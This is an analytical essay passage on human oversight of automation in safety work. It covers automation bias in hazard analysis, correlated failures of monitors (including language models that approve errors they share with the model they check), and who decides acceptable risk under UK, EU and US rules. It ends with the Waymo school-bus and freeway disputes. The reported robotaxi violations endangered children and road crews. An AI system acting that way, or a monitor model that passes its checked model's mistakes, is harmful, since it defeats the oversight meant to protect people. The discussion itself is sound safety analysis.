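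Results were different for open-ended diagnosis. When Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests the difference arises because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, but if it is right, hazard analysis is probably more like open-ended diagnosis than reading mammograms.

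### Reading the machine's analysis first

Judging a system requires judgement at least partly independent of it, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). Umair Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* argues that engineers lose some of that independence when they begin by reading a program's hazard analysis. The "shadow" is the set of hazards they would have considered if they had not read it. Siddique gives four mechanisms:

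- The program's categories frame the problem. If its list for a care robot concentrates on collisions and mechanical faults, engineers may not think about how someone with dementia would react to the robot.
- Engineers spend most of their effort checking what is on the list, because this is a limited task with visible progress, while searching for omissions is open-ended.
- An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the program did not list is more likely to doubt it and drop it.
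- Managers who see a draft appear within minutes shorten the schedule.

Siddique turns these into a formula. Let h be the share of hazards an engineer would find working alone, and a the share the program finds. If one engineer reviews the program's analysis, the share found is

a + (1 − a) × s × t × h

where s is the share of the engineer's ability that survives the first three mechanisms, and t allows for the shortened schedule. Siddique supposes that the program's framing leaves 80% of possible hazards in view, that 30% of the engineer's effort goes into looking for new ones, and that engineers keep 70% of the hazards the program did not list. This gives s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. With 40% less time, t = 0.6. If the engineer would find 85% of hazards alone and the program finds 65%, the result is

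0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer with the program finds 68% of the hazards, compared with 85% without it.

Siddique says that these values are illustrative estimates, not measurements from safety work. Some look too pessimistic. The easiest hazards turn up first, so an engineer who spends 30% of the usual effort on searching will probably find more than 30% of the usual number. The eye-tracking experiment offers a rough check from another field. Its readers kept 39/71, or about 55%, of their ability to find cancers that the AI had missed, whereas Siddique's values leave the engineer with only 10%. Using 55% in the formula gives a result of 81%, which is still slightly worse than the engineer alone.

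The result also depends on what share of hazards the program finds. Siddique puts the break-even point, at which reading the program's analysis first does no harm, at 74%, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%. Even if the program finds 90%, with Siddique's other values an engineer who reads its list first raises the total to only 91%, while separate analyses would find up to 98.5% if the engineer and the program missed hazards independently.

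Siddique compares four ways of working:

| Way of working | What happens | Hazards found, on Siddique's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The program writes the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Engineers and the program work separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | Engineers do the analysis and the program handles formatting and references to standards | 84% |
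| Human-initiated exploration | An engineer writes a list first, then asks the program what is missing | 90% |

The 88% figure is based on three engineers, and the 68% figure on one. With one engineer, the formula for independent analysis gives 84%, slightly less than the engineer finds alone. Merging a second list with the first never removes a hazard, so the assumed values must be inconsistent with one another.

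Engineers have reason to write their own list first whatever these percentages are, because a list they have not yet seen cannot influence them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), whose analysts used language models to suggest accident scenarios, acknowledges that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

### Machines that monitor machines

Machines do not get bored, so they seem better suited than people to monitoring other machines. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare faults and, if necessary, "alarms on alarms", but a machine and its monitor may fail together.

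Suppose each of two monitors misses one danger in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same danger with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's failures are common-cause failures, such as the loss of a shared power supply, which disable both at once. The probability then has two parts:

- shared failures: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- independent failures that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081

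The total is 0.001081, or about one in 925. The second monitor is still worth having, but the pair misses almost 11 times as many dangers as the simple multiplication gives. Adding a third monitor that the same shared causes would disable improves the figure only to about one in 999.

The shared fraction can be higher than the tenth assumed in the example. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They put the shared fraction of dangerous hidden failures at 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and 20% for fire dampers, while an industry handbook gave 5 to 7%. At 20%, the two monitors would miss about one danger in 485. The fraction varied widely between installations, so a plant's own records are a better guide than any average.

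Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models are now old, but this pattern gives little reason to expect newer ones to make more independent errors. A monitoring model that shares an error with the model it checks will approve that error.

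A complex system may therefore need a monitor that is as unlike it as possible. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers pairing a complex safety channel, which probably contains faults, with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. Suppose the complex channel misses one danger in 100 and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel is faulty. Even if a faulty simple channel failed whenever the complex one did, the chance that both miss a given danger would be at most 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

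This is the strongest case for leaving monitoring to machines, but it depends on someone specifying the simple channel correctly. Reactor 6's relief system was simple and worked as designed, but it was too small.

### What the remedies can fix

One way to deal with automation bias and the competence shadow is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the machine's. This suits hazard analysis and important approvals, where people have time to think. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends making people give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of their agreements. These measures take up some of the time that automation was meant to save, and they cannot help when a decision is due within seconds.

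Practice on simulators helps keep operators' skills from fading. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that America's aviation regulator has repeatedly told airlines to keep up their pilots' manual flying. Bainbridge preferred a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulators where that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Simulator practice doesn't prevent lapses of attention, and even a highly skilled operator can miss a change on a display that rarely changes.

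Automatic shutdown removes the need for human attention and skill at the critical moment, though people still have to test it. Bainbridge calls it the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and cheap. It is no use in an aircraft and can cause trouble on a crowded street.

Young and Stanton (2023) argue in *To automate or not to automate* that designers should not give people the job of monitoring automation. Under their "cliff-edge principle", designers should keep a person in active control until a machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then switch in one step. They think the stages in between are the most dangerous, because people come to depend on a system that is almost reliable and are unprepared when it fails. On this view, the interviewee's plan to release the human incrementally would be a mistake.

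They make an exception for narrow tasks that need little conscious thought or exceed human limits, such as stability control in cars. Auto GCAS would qualify too.

Young and Stanton also consider the objection that waiting would lead to more deaths. According to some models, automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton propose using the same sensors to help the driver, for example by displaying the distance to the car in front instead of controlling the speed. That would provide some of the benefit, but a display cannot help a driver who has fallen asleep.

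The principle fits driving quite well. Waymo gave its cars the whole task of driving within limited areas, with no driver expected to take over at a moment's notice. Its cars are not perfectly reliable, but if the company had waited until they were, people would have driven those miles and crashed more often. A better threshold than perfection would be that a system is safer than the person it replaces, without relying on someone to take over when it fails. The Swedish mammogram trial also shows that sharing a task can work when the person stays actively involved.

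### Less automation or more

Weak oversight undermines any safety claim that relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Whether to automate less or more depends on how safe the system would be if its overseer caught no mistakes. If it would still be safer than people doing the work, an inattentive monitor adds little, and the company could better use that person to audit records. Otherwise, the company should leave people in control and use the technology to inform them.

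Adding an overseer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets ten wrong, and an overseer with the power to replace its decisions corrects four of the ten. If the overseer also wrongly changes more than four of the other 9,990, or about one in 2,500, the total number of mistakes rises. This standard gets harder to meet as the system improves. The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it suggests that this can happen in practice, although the trial used only six written cases.

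The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but often they are not. Where stopping is safe, a needless stop only causes a delay, while a missed danger may kill someone, so an overseer who can only stop the system may do far more good than harm even with many false alarms. Letting an overseer tell the system to go ahead is riskier, as the wrong answer to the Waymo in Austin showed. It therefore makes sense to let people stop a system more easily than they can override its decision to stop.

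Hollnagel and Dekker urge caution about removing people because, they argue, designs work partly because the people using them make up for their faults. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each heart operation so that they could follow changes in blood pressure. Accident records include people's mistakes but rarely these adjustments, so a company that looks only at the mistakes will underestimate how much its system depends on its operators. Before removing them, it could record every adjustment they make for several months and test whether the system works without each one.

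In hazard analysis, weak oversight is a reason for engineers to list hazards themselves before they see the program's list, but not to change how much software they use. Nobody has to respond within seconds, and an engineer who misses a hazard that the program found can add it later with almost no effort, so the engineer still gets the full benefit of the program.

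## Who decides how much risk is acceptable and who answers for harm

Even if an engineer and a program together found every hazard at a plant and estimated each risk correctly, someone would still have to decide which risks to reduce, how much to spend on reducing them and which to accept. A common argument is that software cannot take over this decision, however good it becomes, because the decision is only partly a matter of skill.

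### The argument from acceptable risk

Every safety system leaves some risk. A larger relief valve makes a burst less likely but not impossible, and a robotaxi cannot drive without some risk of a crash. Whoever approves such a system accepts a level of risk, even if they never write it down. Measurements can establish how large the risk is and what it would cost to reduce it. Whether it is small enough also depends on how much people value safety compared with other uses of the money, and the people who may be hurt have a claim to a say in that. Better prediction therefore cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

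Hardly anyone disputes that safety systems leave some risk. The claim that people should have a say in the risks they face is a moral one and easier to reject. Someone might think that whoever can prevent the most harm with the money available should decide. But people don't usually reason this way about their own lives. A surgeon may predict the outcome of an operation much better than the patient can, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

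### A guard that costs £1 million

Consider a factory where each of 50 workers has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident with a machine. A £1 million guard would cut this to 1 in 100,000 and last 20 years. The expected number of deaths over that time is:

- without the guard: 50 × 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.1
- with the guard: 50 × 20 × 1/100,000 = 0.01

The guard prevents 0.09 expected deaths, so it costs £1,000,000/0.09, or about £11 million, per death prevented.

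Even if every figure in this result is exactly right, someone must still judge how much it is worth paying to prevent a death before deciding whether to buy the guard. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life itself and the rest is financial, such as lost output. At that value, the guard's benefit is 0.09 × £2,264,000, or about £204,000. The guard costs 4.9 times that, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it.

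British law deliberately favours safety when weighing cost against benefit. A company must take a practicable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The courts have not settled what counts as gross disproportion, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a ratio of cost to benefit of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a ratio above 10 as unlikely even for an explosion that could kill 20 people.

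| Factor | Most the company would have to spend | Must it buy the guard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £204,000 | No |
| 3 | £611,000 | No |
| 10 | £2,040,000 | Yes |

For a risk to workers, the rule of thumb suggests that the company may refuse to buy the guard, but that answer could easily change. If the guard also prevented three injuries over the 20 years that each kept someone off work for a week or more, the benefit would rise to about £341,000, because HSE values each such injury at £45,600. With a factor of 3, the company would then have to buy the guard. If guards of this kind are already good practice in the industry, the company must normally fit one regardless of the calculation, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

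Better prediction could establish how many injuries to expect and whether the risk is really 1 in 10,000, and sometimes that would be enough to decide. If the guard cost 100 times its benefit, for example, no factor that HSE considers likely would require it. In less clear cases, the answer depends on the factor, which nobody can discover by measuring the machine.

The total also doesn't show how the risk is shared. The total would be the same if one worker faced a 1 in 200 chance of death every year and the other 49 faced none, which most people would find much worse. HSE therefore expects companies to consider the risk to each individual as well as the total.

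The value of a safety measure also depends on whose losses are counted. HSE estimates that a fatal workplace accident costs the victim and family about £2 million, the government £140,900 and the employer £111,200. A program set to minimise the employer's own costs would value the guard at about £10,000, while one set to minimise the cost to society would value it at £204,000, even if both predicted accidents equally well.

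### Values that nobody stated

People at industrial plants often decide how much risk is acceptable without realising it. *AI and Process Safety Ethics*, from the process-safety blog psmreport, gives the example of a consequence matrix, a table that teams use to rank hazards. One level covers financial losses of $10 million or more as well as a death or several serious injuries. The blog concludes that the matrix values a life at $10 million. That figure is a little too exact, because the level has no upper limit, but a team that uses the matrix does treat a death and a $10 million loss as equally urgent.

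A team using a risk matrix can override it when the result seems wrong. Software needs explicit weights and limits, so psmreport expects automation to force companies to state their values and name who chose them. This would be a real benefit, but it is less certain with software that learns from examples, because a program trained on a company's past decisions could learn the value the company places on a life without anyone writing it down.

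### Could a machine be given the decision?

One reply to the argument from acceptable risk is that machines could learn what people want. Software could ask each of the 50 workers how they would weigh the guard against higher pay, or infer it from the jobs they have taken. Asking would work better, because taking a dangerous job when no other was available reveals little about what risk a worker considers fair. The workers would also disagree, so somebody would have to decide whether to follow the majority, average the answers or give extra weight to those in most danger.

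Predicting people's answers is also different from letting them decide. Even a perfect election forecast would not justify cancelling the election, because the winner's right to govern comes from the votes. But factories seldom hold votes on machine guards, and a program that consulted every worker might give them more say than they have now.

Consistency is a better argument for software. If two factories have the same risk, it is hard to justify fitting a guard in only one because its manager is more cautious. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths, partly to make decisions more consistent. The government expects this to increase spending on safety in some areas and reduce it in others. Software could apply one value to thousands of decisions, whereas people get tired and can be swayed by colleagues. But someone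 must still choose the value, and a bad choice would affect every decision.

A parliament could also pass a law giving a certified program final authority over machine guards. Workers would have had a say through their representatives, though a distant one. The argument from acceptable risk doesn't rule this out, and people already accept relief valves that open without a person deciding each time.

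Legislators would still have to choose which decisions to delegate under such a law, what the program should aim for, what it may never do, how people could appeal and when to take the authority back. They could delegate parts of these tasks too, for example by letting a second program hear appeals. They could even make the whole arrangement permanent, which would leave no decisions to humans. This is possible, but it would mean accepting every future decision of the program on behalf of people not yet born, which is a strong reason against it.

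The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the authority to set acceptable risk has to come from people. It does not support the stronger conclusion its defenders often want, that a person has to exercise that authority in each case.

### Competence and accountability

Someone who usually decides well is competent, but they are accountable only if others can require them to explain a decision, put it right and bear some of the consequences. An excellent engineer is still accountable when a pressure vessel bursts. Even a program with a perfect record cannot bear consequences such as paying compensation or losing a professional licence.

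Professional bodies tend to mix arguments about competence with arguments about who should decide. The American Society of Safety Professionals holds in a position statement (ASSP, 2024) that AI should enhance its members' skills and not replace human judgement. It wants professionals to oversee AI so that decisions take account of context, ethics and workers' exposure to danger. Taking account of context and exposure is a matter of competence, which software may acquire, so that part of the argument could stop being valid. The society also has an interest in the outcome because its members' jobs are at stake.

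Accountability doesn't require a person to make every decision either. Employers already answer for machines that nobody controls from moment to moment. The test of gross disproportion comes from a 1949 judgment about a British coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes its requirement that "a computation must be made by the owner", weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The owner could have software do the computation but would still have to defend the result in court.

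Accountability requires someone identifiable to answer for harm. If an automated analysis misses a hazard, the plant's owner may blame the vendor, the vendor may blame the company that trained the model, and that company may blame the owner's drawings. The owner could also make an employee responsible, but if that employee has neither the time nor the information to question the program, this would provide someone to blame without making anything safer.

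Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, recommends settling who owns each AI-supported decision before the AI has any authority over a hazardous plant. Koelemij, a consultant with over 45 years in process automation, would let AI advise and optimise but never change shutdown logic or trip settings. This sensibly guards against an AI that is wrong or that an attacker has manipulated. It would also stop the AI from correcting a dangerous setting, so the AI would need a quick way to propose the change to a named engineer.

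### What the rules require in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a fully automated safety function could comply.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety laws.

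The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also changes the definition of a safety component, which helps to determine whether a system is high-risk. The term now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger either. Under the preamble to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines the intended purpose. Without the part about failure, a company might therefore avoid the label by describing its product as a convenience.

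A program that drafts hazard analyses in an office is probably not a component of any product, so the oversight duty may not apply to it, even though a hazard it misses could kill someone.

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into this regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation already requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm-machinery association CEMA, it also provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machines, who receives alerts and can stop a machine, restart it or move it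 to a safe position.

American law is more specific about who does the analysis. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety rule covers plants that hold large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. It requires a team to carry out the hazard analysis. At least one member must be an employee with experience of that process, and one must know the method of analysis. The employer must also consult workers and their representatives about it.

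A program is not an employee, so a plant covered by the rule cannot comply by running software alone, however good the software is. The rule requires experience to ensure competence, and legislators might reasonably drop that requirement if programs outperformed experienced people. Consultation also gives workers a say, so better programs would not remove the whole reason for requiring it.

International standards are less settled. ISO/IEC Technical Report 5469, published in January 2024, offers guidance on AI in functional safety but sets no requirements. It separates AI that forms part of a safety function from AI that engineers use while developing one. It also sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that could be covered with additional methods, and those for which no known method is enough. ISO and IEC have since worked on a fuller specification,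 TS 22440.

None of these rules sets an acceptable level of risk for a given plant or fleet, so someone with the power to stop a system has to decide when its risk is too high. Two recent decisions about Waymo had opposite outcomes.

### Austin's request

On 20 November 2025, lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo about its cars illegally passing school buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) lists 19 cases since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five cases happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they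 would obey the law.

Waymo decided to keep its cars running. The district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the district's five cases may have happened before that update was complete.

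NHTSA, the federal regulator, knew of the dispute. On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of its defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped or planned to stop. The email contained no order to stop.

Waymo and the district disagreed partly about facts, such as whether the update worked, but they also used different standards. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, while the district wanted a guarantee, which no human driver could give. Stopping the cars for eight hours a day might have led to more injuries overall, if people who crash more often than the cars had driven the same trips. A good model could estimate that effect, but it could not determine how many crashes prevented elsewhere would justify a given danger to children getting off a bus, who were not Waymo's customers.

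In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether people outside the company should help make such decisions. He also points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking data to keep away from the buses, instead of stopping service. He thinks a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a points system for robotaxis like the one for human drivers. Since one piece of software drives thousands of cars, the points would have to allow for how many buses they meet.

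An automated system could have made the Austin decision within seconds by counting reports from the bus cameras and suspending service during school hours once they passed a limit. Violations averaged 1.5 a week, so a limit of one a week would have stopped the cars, while a limit of three would usually have let them run. The dispute would then have been about the limit, and if Waymo had set it, the decision would have stayed with the company.

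### California's order

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the power that the school district lacked, because Waymo needs DMV permits. On 11 November 2026, the DMV restricted Waymo's permits for passenger service and driverless testing, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports.

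The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars that kept entering active construction zones. According to CBS News, an earlier restriction had not prevented the latest incidents. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It said it would work with the state and keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways even though the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An average over all roads can improve while the danger to road crews grows, and those crews get nothing from the service in return. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, which seems right for a hazard that remained after an attempted fix.

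Waymo almost certainly knew more about its cars than the DMV did, but competence alone did not give it the authority to make the decision. Waymo can also be cautious when it decides for itself. In April 2026 its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. But the company loses money whenever its cars stop, and the people in the construction zones had no part in the committee's decisions. The committee is also not accountable to the public in the way the DMV is.

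Software could also have made much of this decision, and faster. A permit could be suspended automatically after two entries into closed lanes within a month, and a program could apply that rule the same day. Officials would first have had to decide that repeated near misses, without a single injury, counted as an imminent hazard, but they could then write that decision down for future cases. California's newer rules on emergencies instead leave room for judgement. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a company whose cars enter an area officials have closed may have its permit restricted or suspended, depending on the circumstances.

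The DMV will lift the freeway order when Waymo shows that its corrections work. By the 3/n rule, 300 closures in a row without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than one closure in 100, and 3,000 would show that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000. A program could run the tests and count the results, but the DMV has to choose which standard to demand on behalf of the people working behind the cones.
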